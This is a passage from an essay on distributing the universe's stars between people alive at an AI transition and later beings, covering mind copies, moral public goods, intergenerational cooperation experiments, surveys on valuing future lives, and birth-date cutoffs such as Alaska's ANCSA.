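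The others would have good reason to copy themselves too. If all ten people made 90 copies, each group would be back to 100 stars, but each individual would have only 1.1. Nobody would gain from this, but anyone who made no copies while the others did would lose almost all their stars.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest several remedies for similar problems with welfare payments and votes. People who create new minds could post a bond to cover the minds' needs, governments could issue a limited number of permits to create them, or a person who copies herself could share her voting power with her copies. The table applies these remedies to the stars.

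| Rule | Stars for all the Claras | Stars for each Clara | Stars for each other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per head, 90 copies | 910 | 10 | 10 |
| One permitted copy, then equal shares per head | 182 | 91 | 91 |
| Copies divide Clara's share, 90 copies | 100 | 1.1 | 100 |
| Clara gives each copy at least five stars from her own share, 19 copies | 100 | 5 | 100 |

Permits only reduce the reward for copying. Making the copies divide Clara's share removes it, but she could leave them with next to nothing. The last rule is the best of these because it protects the other nine people and prevents Clara from creating people she can't support. If each living person had 12.5 million stars, this rule would hardly restrict them, since Clara could make more than 12 million copies even at one star each.

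Copies wouldn't stay identical, and after a thousand years apart two Claras might have different friends, beliefs and needs. Hendrycks's formula could allow for this by giving each a larger weight as they diverged. But he proposes it as an account of what an individual should care about. It would make a poor property rule, because Clara could increase her group's share by giving every copy different memories.

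Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies could hold some rights and responsibilities jointly, just as we hold a person responsible for what she did when she was younger. They point out that two copies may be more alike than one person is at two distant times. This is a problem for anyone who wants Clara to keep her galaxies for a billion years but denies her copies any part of them, because a copy she made yesterday is more like her today than she will be by then.

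### Later beings chosen by the living

Living people could find something to do with all the universe's resources, but their prior claim depends on who would benefit. If copies and far-future selves are effectively new people, a universe filled with Clara's copies and future selves would mostly benefit later beings whom she had chosen because they resembled her.

That weakens the necessitarian argument for exclusive ownership, which depends on more resources making living people better off. If the billionth copy is a new person, her happiness gives the living no extra claim, and they would lose little by leaving her galaxies to someone else.

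Clara might still badly want her copies to exist, as many people want children, and refusing her the resources would then frustrate a real wish. But she would be asking for the authority to decide who lives in the universe, and neither the risk she bore nor her own needs can justify giving her that much authority.

She could instead insist that all the copies are her. Then one person wants 125 billion stars, and her wants may have no limit. But she is still only one claimant, however many bodies or computers she occupies, so copying herself doesn't entitle her to a larger share. If the copies are separate people, each may have her own claim, but these are the claims of later beings and have no priority over anyone else's.

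## What later beings would receive if the living owned everything

If living people owned every galaxy, they could still give most of them away. Nearly everyone cares about their own children, many people give to strangers, and few would have a use for 125 billion stars. Exclusive ownership might not leave later beings poor, then. Their share would depend on what the owners wanted and whether they could act together.

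### Children and heirs

Owners could give each later person many stars by donating a small share of their holdings, if they spread the gifts evenly. If there are 10²¹ stars and the owners gave away 1% of them, each of 10¹⁶ later people could have 1,000. A mother with 125 billion stars could give a billion to each of 100 children and still have 25 billion left.

Family gifts might come close to an equal division on average. If the population grew by 1% a year for 1,400 years, there would be about 1.1 million people for every original owner. If each owner's stars passed in equal shares to that many descendants, each descendant would have about 110,000 stars. But people don't all have the same number of descendants, and some owners would have sold their galaxies early and have nothing to pass on. A digital mind created by a company might have no family to inherit from.

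Bequests would also come slowly. At the death rate in Bostrom's model, half of the original owners would still be alive after 990 years, so their children could wait many centuries for an inheritance. Owners who uploaded themselves might never die. Later beings would then depend mostly on what owners gave away during their lives, and those without rich relatives would depend on the generosity of strangers.

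### Why owners who care might still give nothing

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), by Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, explains how this generosity could fail even if every owner wanted later beings to do well. A moral public good is something many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Each of them is glad it exists whether or not she helped pay for it, so each would rather let others pay.

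Suppose 1,000 people own one galaxy each. An owner can fill her galaxy with copies of herself, which only she cares about, or with a happy civilization, which all 1,000 care about. Each owner values a galaxy of her own copies at 100 points and a happy civilization in any galaxy at 1 point. The table shows her total.

| | The other 999 make copies | The other 999 create happy civilizations |
|---|---|---|
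| She makes copies | 100 | 1,099 |
| She creates a happy civilization | 1 | 1,000 |

Whatever the others do, she is 99 points better off making copies. If everyone reasons this way, there are no happy civilizations, and each owner gets 100 points instead of the 1,000 each would have had if they had all contributed. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with 1,000 players, and later beings lose 1,000 galaxies because of it.

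Whether owners would want the deal depends on how many of them there are. With only 50, contributing would give each of them 50 points instead of 100, so they wouldn't want it. A single owner of all 1,000 galaxies would get 100,000 points from copies and only 1,000 from happy civilizations. For this reason Forethought tentatively favours distributing power widely, as long as people can coordinate.

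In Forethought's model, 10 billion people have $10,000 each. They want basic comforts, but each additional comfort matters less to them. They also value a dollar spent on copies of themselves five billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good. If they act separately, each spends $400 on comforts and $9,600 on copies. If they act together, even these almost entirely selfish people each spend $100 on comforts and $9,900 on the shared good.

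These results depend on what people want. If each person badly wants one galaxy and has no selfish use for a second, a sole owner of 1,000 galaxies would keep one and could give away 999, whereas 1,000 people who owned one each might all keep theirs. Forethought also notes that people today rarely give more when they learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they thought. People seem to set aside a fixed fraction of their money to give. If owners gave away a fixed 1%, coordination would not raise it to 2%.

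### Taxes, contracts and norms

Governments usually pay for public goods by taxing everyone, and Forethought thinks this is the best available solution for galaxies too. Owners would vote on what to fund, and all of them would have to contribute. Later beings would benefit more if they could vote once they existed. But a government that can tax galaxies for the benefit of later beings has taken back part of what exclusive ownership gave the living, and in Forethought's model it would take 99%.

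Voluntary contracts would respect ownership better, but Forethought doubts they would work. In an assurance contract, people pay only if enough others sign. If everyone has to sign, one stubborn or confused person can block it. If 90% is enough, each person hopes to be among the 10% who don't pay.

Forethought calculates how often a contract with a 90% threshold would succeed. With 1,000 people who value the shared good 1% as much as their own projects, the chance is about one in three. With 100 million people who value it 0.001% as much, the chance is one in 100,000, even though each signatory would give up $1 and get the equivalent of $900. If they valued it 0.1% as much, the chance would be 99%.

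Advanced AI could make contracts easier to write and enforce, but it could also create new ways to avoid contributing to them. Someone who expected a contract could alter her own mind so that she no longer cared about later beings. The organizers would then have no reason to include her, and the others would provide what she used to want without her contribution. If everyone did this, no one would have a reason to sign the contract.

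Social pressure might also lead owners to give to later beings, since giving may win them admiration. *Positive reputation for altruism toward future generations* examines how people judge such giving when it leaves others who are alive now worse off. Forethought expects social pressure to work best in communities of hundreds or thousands, which may be too small to include everyone whose contribution would matter.

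Forethought also discusses evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe or a wider multiverse contains many minds that reason as an owner does, her decision to contribute is evidence that they will contribute too. Leaving it to others is then less attractive, because she should expect them to do the same. This reasoning might lead even a sole owner of everything within reach to contribute, but only if she accepted a disputed theory of how to make decisions.

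Successful coordination could also have bad results. People might agree to fund something worthless or harmful, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers. A group that pools its resources to pursue one goal may be easier to threaten. Smaller groups might prefer to cooperate among themselves. For example, a nationalist who cares 100 times as much about benefits to his country as about benefits to everyone would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots than with 10 billion people worldwide. And if humans mainly value minds like their own, they might fund a universe of happy humans and leave little for digital minds very different from us.

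### The intergenerational goods game

Experiments give some idea of what people leave for successors who can't repay them. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues recruited Americans online to play in groups of five, called generations. Each group had a pool of 100 units, from which each player could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, all later groups got nothing. Each group had an 80% chance of being followed by another.

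When players chose individually, 68% took no more than their fair share of 10 units, but only 4 of the 18 games that reached a second generation still had a full pool by then. Two pools were left by the third generation and none by the fourth.

Hauser and colleagues then had each group vote. Every player proposed an amount, and everyone received the median of the five proposals. All 20 pools in this version survived every generation.

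A vote helps so much because only three of the five players need to be moderate for the median to be moderate. If each player has a 68% chance of being moderate, at least three will be about 81% of the time, but all five will be only about 15% of the time. Voting also raised the share of moderate players to 88%, probably because nobody had to fear that someone greedier would make their restraint pointless. At 88%, a moderate majority is about 99% likely.

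The vote has to bind everybody. In another version of the game, three players followed the median of their own votes and the other two took as much as they liked. When Hauser and colleagues simulated 15 generations using the players' actual decisions, 1.5% of pools survived under this partial voting, compared with 84% under full voting. An agreement among only some of the countries that can launch probes could fail in the same way.

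The main result has held up in a replication. Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment as one of 21 in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, and FORRT's record of *Cooperating with the future* lists the replication as successful.

Later studies changed the rules:

- Lohse and Waichman (2020), in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, let players punish others in their own generation. Groups rarely provided for their successors without punishment, and punishment only partly solved the problem.
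- Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021), in *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density*, gave players a 50% chance of inheriting the resource themselves. This made them more cooperative, except when they heard recordings of people chatting, which may have made the group seem larger.
- Kamijo and colleagues asked one member of each group of three to speak for future people. According to *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (2021), this led groups to make more sustainable choices.

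The second experiment suggests that owners who expected to live for 1,400 years would take better care of their galaxies. But they would be saving the galaxies for themselves, so later beings would benefit only if the owners eventually shared.

This is encouraging about people's motives, but the stakes were tiny. Players in the original game could win at most $1 on top of a 50-cent fee, so taking a fair share cost them about 50 cents. Hauser and colleagues point out that people are about as generous in similar games with stakes ten times higher, but those stakes are still far smaller than a galaxy. Larger stakes might make people greedier, but they might also make generosity easier, because a second galaxy may be worth less to its owner than 50 cents is to someone doing online tasks.

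The proportion people have to give up matters too. Each time Hauser and colleagues lowered the amount a group could safely take by 10 units, the chance that the pool survived fell by about 15 percentage points, even with voting. An equal division among 10¹⁶ people would leave each living owner with less than a millionth of her stars, a far larger sacrifice than any experiment has tested.

Galaxies also differ from the pool because their fuel doesn't refill completely. The players couldn't prevent the next generation from existing or reject the vote, since the experimenters controlled the money, but someone who owned a billion galaxies might be able to do both.

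### What people say about later lives

In surveys, people say they care about future generations. *Responsibility to future generations* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2024) analysed answers from 109,513 Europeans surveyed between 2009 and 2011. In every one of the 34 countries except Latvia (48%), most people agreed that reforms should benefit future generations "even if that means making some sacrifices now". Political views made almost no difference (a correlation of 0.03). But respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, and they weren't told how large the sacrifices would be.

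Questions that force a choice reveal more. SoGive's *How do you value lives in the far future versus lives today?* (2019) found that 18% of its sample preferred saving one life today to saving 1,000 lives in 500 years.

Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time*, asked Americans to choose between a 50% chance of saving one person now and some chance of saving people in the future. The future option would save one person in the version given to a sample of 489, and ten in the version given to another sample of 499. The table shows how likely the future rescue had to be, on average, before people thought it as good as the present one.

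| Years in the future | Chance needed to save one person | Chance needed to save ten people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58.4% | 51.8% |
| 1,000 | 60.1% | 56.6% |
| 10,000 | 62.1% | 60.5% |
| 100,000 | 65.5% | 62.7% |

Time has a moderate effect. In the second sample, tolerance for uncertainty fell by about half a standard deviation between 100 and 100,000 years. The number of lives has a much stranger effect. The first column implies that a life in 100,000 years is worth about three quarters of a life today. Ten such lives should then be worth more than seven lives today, and people should accept about a 7% chance of saving them. They wanted 62.7%, which implies that each future life is worth only about 8% of a present one.

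Part of the difference could come from who was included, since the averages cover only people who switched cleanly from one option to the other, and they made up less than half of each sample. But people seem to have mostly compared "now" with "later" and paid little attention to how many lives were at stake, so it is hard to infer a reliable weight for later beings from their answers.

Even the lower weight gives little support to exclusive ownership. If shares are proportional to weights, and each of 10¹⁶ later people counts for 8% of a living person, the living together would get about 0.001% of the stars. But we can't infer from a survey about rescuing people whether owners would hand over the rest.

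Some of this preference may reflect doubt about whether help would reach anyone. Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) list uncertainty among the reasons people discount later lives, along with limited imagination and a lack of affinity with distant strangers. Five studies with 1,652 people in *Moral Future-Thinking* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2024) also found that people favour the present when judging who has moral standing.

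### Whether people want new lives to exist

Owners would also decide whether to bring later beings into existence. Narveson's slogan that we are neutral about making happy people describes ordinary opinion poorly. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of a million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy, then imagine adding one person. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning no change, participants rated adding an extremely happy person at 5.06 on average, about one standard deviation above neutral. They rated adding an extremely unhappy person at 3.08, about three quarters of a standard deviation below neutral. The two effects were not significantly different in size, so participants didn't show the asymmetry many philosophers defend.

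A second study with 369 people compared an empty world with one that already contained 10 billion people. Adding a happy person to the empty world scored 5.64, or 1.41 standard deviations above neutral. Adding one to the populated world scored 4.74, or 0.69 standard deviations above neutral. Owners who felt the same way might be keen to settle a few galaxies but see less point in settling the last billion.

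Stijn Bruers, who evaluated the paper for The Unjournal, has only weak confidence in the result because he expects people's views to depend on the options they are comparing. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, people would create a new world only if it had about 100 happy inhabitants for every unhappy one. Many owners might then leave their galaxies empty for fear of creating misery.

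People may also think a happy life would be good without being willing to give up resources to create it. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* surveyed 2,147 people in the United States and China, and they wanted society to spend much more on preventing extinction. The median American put the risk of extinction this century at 5%, but respondents thought it would have to be about 30% before preventing it became the highest priority. Someone who owned a galaxy could likewise sincerely want a flourishing universe and still put her own plans for the galaxy first.

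### Goodwill and claims

Suppose the owners are generous, and two people born in 2300 each have the use of 100,000 stars. Ada has a right to hers, while Ben's belong to his great-grandmother, who lets him use them. They are equally rich, but Ben has to stay on good terms with her. If she dislikes his religion or his choice of wife, she can ask him to leave, and he will have no grounds for complaint. If he is a digital mind running on her computers, she can switch him off. Critics of relying on owners' goodwill think this dependence is wrong even if the owners never abuse it, because people's lives shouldn't be subject to someone else's will.

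The natural reply is that how people live matters more than who holds the title. Someone who receives a million stars as a gift is better off than someone who has a right to only one, and a right that nobody enforces does little for its holder. If owners would give later beings nearly everything, insisting on a formal claim could provoke a conflict that left everyone worse off.

The reply is strongest when gifts are permanent. If Ben's great-grandmother signs the stars over to him, he owns them as securely as Ada owns hers and no longer has to please his great-grandmother. Part of the objection remains, because she still chose him over others who might have needed them more.

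The case for letting the living own everything is much weaker if later beings depend on the owners' continued generosity. Suppose there is a 1% chance each century that the owners stop being generous. Their generosity would then have about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and a 0.004% chance of lasting 100,000, while the stars could support people for billions of years. Even someone who cares only about outcomes should therefore want later beings to have stars of their own that the first owners can't take back.

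## Who counts as alive at the transition

Any rule that reserves stars for people alive at the transition has to define who counts as alive. This is true whether the rule grants exclusive ownership or only a guaranteed minimum, since a child who misses the cutoff is excluded either way. Each reason for giving living people priority also implies its own definition of who counts.

### Six hard cases

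The table applies five of these grounds to people near the boundary, and to one AI system. (Cryonics means preserving someone at a very low temperature after legal death, in the hope that later medicine can revive her.)

| | Risk borne | Contribution | First possession | Present existence | Bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who dies a year before | In part | Yes | No | No | No |
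| A child born a year after | No, if the danger is over | No | Only of what is left | No | No |
| An embryo | Disputed | No | Only of what is left | Only if it will be born whatever people choose | No |
| A person preserved by cryonics | Yes, if revival is possible | Yes, for earlier work | Only of what is left | Disputed | No |
| A past scientist | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| An AI system already running | Yes, if it has interests | Yes | Yes, if it gets there first and owns its labour | Yes, if it has interests | Yes |

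Combining the grounds doesn't solve the problem. If a person must meet all five, a baby born the day before the date fails, because she has built nothing and can't bargain. If one is enough, dead mathematicians such as Boole qualify.

The embryo is the most important case in practice, because about 100 million people at any time are conceived but not yet born. A disaster that killed everyone would have killed them too, so it is hard to see why a claim based on risk should start at birth. A frozen embryo's claim is more doubtful, since someone still has to decide whether to implant it.

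Only a few hundred people have been cryonically preserved, so including them would barely reduce anyone else's share. A sensible rule might reserve a share for each of them until it was clear whether revival worked. But suppose a woman preserved today wakes up in 2200. If she should have a share because she will be alive then, so should a child born that year. Her claim would take priority over the child's only if it had some other basis, such as her earlier work.

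AI systems could qualify on all five grounds, although "living people" means humans by definition. *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario in which billions of AIs work on making AI safe before anyone builds superintelligence, so they contribute far more than most people do. One argument for excluding them is that they have no interests. If they do have interests, giving humans priority requires a reason beyond these five grounds.

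### What a year's difference would do

According to Our World in Data's *Births and deaths*, 132 million babies were born in 2025 and 63 million people died. The rates in INED's *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute, come to about 133 million births and 64 million deaths in a population of 8.3 billion. Both sources use United Nations projections.

Moving the date one year later would add about 132 million children and exclude about 63 million people who died in the meantime. Moving it just one day later would add 362,000 people and exclude 173,000.

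Under exclusive ownership, adding a year's births to 8 billion owners would cut each owner's share from 125 billion stars to 123 billion. Leaving the children out would deprive each of them of 123 billion stars and give everyone else two billion more.

The transition will probably take years, so anyone who counts the people alive when it happens has to choose a date. If it takes the decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, about 1.3 billion people will be born during it. In Plan A, the date could be 2033, when the citizen's dividend begins, the mid-2030s, when AIs reach the level of top human geniuses, or 2040, when superintelligence follows. At today's birth rate, 924 million people would be born between the start of 2033 and the start of 2040. *Introducing Plan A* says that if the AIs need until 2100 to be sure superintelligence is safe,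 people should wait. By then, the people born in the meantime could outnumber everyone alive today.

The grounds for priority point to different moments in this scenario. Most people's contribution might end in the mid-2030s, when AIs can do most white-collar work, but the danger would last until superintelligence had proved safe. A claim based on possession would begin with the first probes. A child born in 2037 would have faced the most dangerous moment without having helped build anything.

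People would also have selfish reasons to prefer one date over another. A 90-year-old would want an early date, and a couple hoping for children would want a late one. Including everyone alive at any point in the transition would be more generous, but people would still have to agree on when it ended.

### The child born a day late

Suppose the date is the end of 2039. Opponents of priority can argue like this:

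1. A child born on 31 December 2039 has a claim to 125 billion stars.
2. A child born the next day is almost identical in every way that could matter. Both were in the womb during the same danger, neither has built anything, and they have the same needs.
3. People who differ very little in what matters should have claims that differ very little.
4. So the child born on 1 January has a claim to nearly 125 billion stars, the child born on 2 January has a claim to nearly as many as that, and so on.

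If each child has exactly the same claim as one born the day before, a child born in a million years has a full claim and the living have no priority. But this reasoning resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. If each day's delay in birth instead makes a child's claim 0.01% smaller, the differences add up. A child born a year later has a claim about 4% smaller, and one born a century later has a claim 97% smaller.

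So the argument shows that claims shouldn't suddenly drop to nothing, but it doesn't rule out a decline. Date of birth alone doesn't justify that decline, but risk can if the danger fades gradually, because children born later face less of it.

The argument can also weaken the claim of the baby born on 31 December. She hasn't contributed anything, and if the danger built up over twenty years, she lived with it for one day. Someone who bases priority on what people did or endured might conclude that she should get very little, not that the next day's baby should get a lot.

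A defender of priority could deny the second step. Suppose superintelligence either kills everyone at noon on a particular day or turns out to be safe. Anyone alive at noon was then in danger, unlike anyone conceived later. This difference is real, but it puts the line at conception, months before birth, and affects only compensation for risk, which is worth much less than a star.

Presentists can say that existence is not a matter of degree either. But who exists depends on when somebody makes the decision. If a parliament postponed its vote on the galaxies by a week, the 2.5 million people born that week would also count.

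### Sharp lines in law

Defenders of a single date can also reply that the law often draws arbitrary lines. A woman who turns 18 the day after an election can't vote in it, though she is no less sensible than someone born two days earlier. Officials can't test everybody's judgement, and a clear rule stops them from playing favourites.

Someone too young to vote in one election can vote in a later one, because everyone who lives long enough turns 18. But someone born in 2040 can never meet a cutoff that requires being born by 2039.

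The closest real case is the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971. Fitzpatrick (2021) explains in *Alaska Native Lands and the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act (ANCSA)* that the act ended Alaska Natives' claims to more than 360 million acres in return for about 45 million acres and $962.5 million. Congress set up corporations to hold most of the land, and by 1973 roughly 74,000 people had enrolled as shareholders. They had to have been born by 11:59 p.m. on 18 December 1971, the day the act became law, according to White's *A Tradition of Belonging*.

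The birth cutoff divided some families. Brown, reporting for the Juneau Empire, described a 28-year-old man who received $6,000 in dividends in one year from his Native corporations. His 25-year-old sister got nothing and couldn't vote for the board. People call her generation the "afterborns".

Inheritance has only partly closed the gap. Anchorage Daily News' *ANCSA made only Natives born before December 1971 corporate shareholders* (2021) describes Justin Gatten, then 37, who was renting a Quonset hut outside Utqiagvik with his wife and four children. The local corporation had received 340 square miles around the town. Its original shareholders each got 100 shares and could receive a house plot. Gatten had inherited ten shares from his mother and couldn't yet apply for a plot.

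*Public Law 100-241* (1988) let existing shareholders decide whether people born after the date should take part. New shares usually reduce the dividends on old ones, so shareholders who vote to issue them may lose money. GAO's *Regional Alaska Native Corporations* reports that shareholders of five of the 13 regional corporations had agreed to issue new shares by 2012. By 2021 half of the 12 larger regional corporations had done so, but only about half a dozen of the more than 150 village corporations had, partly because small corporations have to pay for lawyers and actuaries.

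Some people who missed the cutoff date defend it. Gerad Godfrey was born in 1972 and watched his older siblings collect thousands of dollars in dividends. He still opposes issuing new shares in Afognak Native Corporation, which pays about $20,000 a year on 100 shares. He points out that the original shareholders gave up early payouts so that the company could build the business that now pays for everyone. This is a good argument for reserving the profits for the original shareholders, but not for reserving the land, which belonged to everybody's ancestors.

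The Alaskan experience is encouraging in that many shareholders voted to share. But they were deciding whether to share with their own children and grandchildren, whereas the owners of galaxies would mostly be deciding whether to share with strangers.

A sharp cutoff can be fair even when the stakes are large. A crude rule makes sense when a more precise one would be too hard to apply, as with a voting age, which avoids testing every voter's judgement. But governments already record when people are born, so a rule that graded shares of the stars by birth date would be little harder to apply than a single cutoff, and it would prevent an enormous and permanent loss. The strongest argument for a single date is that disputes over galaxies could lead to war, and a simple line leaves less to argue about. But a published formula would leave nearly as little room for dispute.

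### Tapers, periods and reserves

Several rules would make the cutoff less abrupt. One could give a full share to everyone alive on the transition date and steadily smaller shares to people born later, falling to zero for those born a century after it. Another could extend full shares to everyone born within 50 years of the date. At today's birth rate, either rule would add the equivalent of 6.6 billion full shares. A third could give people alive on the date 0.01% of the stars and hold the rest in reserve, from which each person born later would receive the same amount as each of them. The table assumes 10²¹ stars and 8 billion living people.

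| Time of birth | Single date | Taper over a century | Everyone born within 50 years | 99.99% in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A day before | 125 billion stars | 68 billion | 68 billion | 12.5 million |
| A day after | None | 68 billion | 68 billion | 12.5 million |
| 40 years after | None | 41 billion | 68 billion | 12.5 million |
| 60 years after | None | 27 billion | None | 12.5 million |
| 1,000 years after | None | None | None | 12.5 million |

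The taper removes the sudden drop but leaves out everyone born after the first century, who could be nearly everyone who ever lives. It suits people who think priority is based on a danger that fades over time. The 50-year rule gives newcomers the same total number of stars but divides them among half as many people, and it moves the sudden drop instead of removing it.

The United States already has a scheme that limits eligibility by birth date. According to the IRS, the government contributes $1,000 to an investment account for citizens born from the start of 2025 to the end of 2028. A baby born on December 31, 2024 misses it by a day. Scripps News reported that Michael and Susan Dell funded $250 each for 25 million children who don't qualify for the $1,000.

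The reserve works much better for later people. At today's birth rate it would last about 600,000 years, though it would run out far sooner if people created large numbers of digital minds. *Splitting the Sun Equally* (2026) sketches a rule that would never shut out later people. Each person would own an equal slice of the Sun's output, and companies that collect more than their slice would pay rent to other owners. Every new person would make the slices a little smaller, so owners couldn't know how much they would have in a thousand years, and copies could claim slices too.

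Alaska's corporations have found other compromises. Kuukpik gave descendants 50 shares each and will add five a year for a decade, bringing them to the 100 that original shareholders typically got. Doyon gives 30 shares at birth and another 70 at age 18. Sealaska enrols descendants at 18, and when it began admitting them, it gave elders 100 extra non-voting shares. These rules delay the loss to older owners instead of permanently giving younger people less. Sealaska's extra shares also suggest a way to compensate living people for the risk they bore, by giving them more stars but no more say over everyone else's.

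### What an announced date would do

If people knew the transition date in advance, some would try to have their children before it. In May 2010 the Spanish government announced that it would stop paying a €2,500 bonus for babies born after the end of the year. Borra, González and Sevilla (2016), in *The Impact of Scheduling Birth Early on Infant Health*, found that more than 2,000 families moved a birth from January to December by inducing labour or bringing forward a caesarean. As a result, the babies weighed about 250 grams less and together had more than 600 extra hospital stays in their first few months. University-educated mothers were more likely to move the date, so the families who gained tended not to be those who most needed the money.

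*Born on the First of July*, by Gans and Leigh, describes the opposite problem in Australia, where some parents postponed births to qualify for a $3,000 bonus the government had announced for babies born from 1 July 2004.

Financial incentives don't always have a large effect on when births happen. *New Evidence on Taxes and the Timing of Birth* found that an extra $1,000 of American tax benefits raised the chance of a late-December birth by only about one percentage point, partly because parents were confused about who was eligible. But few parents would be unaware of a birth deadline that determined who could own galaxies. Some people will also move a birth without a financial incentive. Births in the United States and Australia surged in the first week of January 2000, apparently because parents wanted millennium babies.

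The Spanish parents had less than eight months' notice, too little to conceive another child in time. With several years' notice, people could have extra children just to collect their shares. Requiring people to be alive on the date would also give families a reason to keep dying relatives on life support until then. Paying the share to the estate of anyone who died after the announcement would prevent that.

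Governments could stop people from timing births by choosing a cutoff date that had already passed. But if they announced in 2040 that only people born before 2030 counted, they would exclude more than a billion living children.

A taper would reduce the rush but might not end it. In the example above, a child loses about 1.9 million stars for each day her birth is delayed, so in a week she loses more than the 12.5 million that the reserve would give her. With the reserve, a child born a week later gets the same share, so her parents have no reason to hurry. They might still have more children in order to control the children's stars. Holding each share in trust until the child turned 18 would remove much of that temptation.
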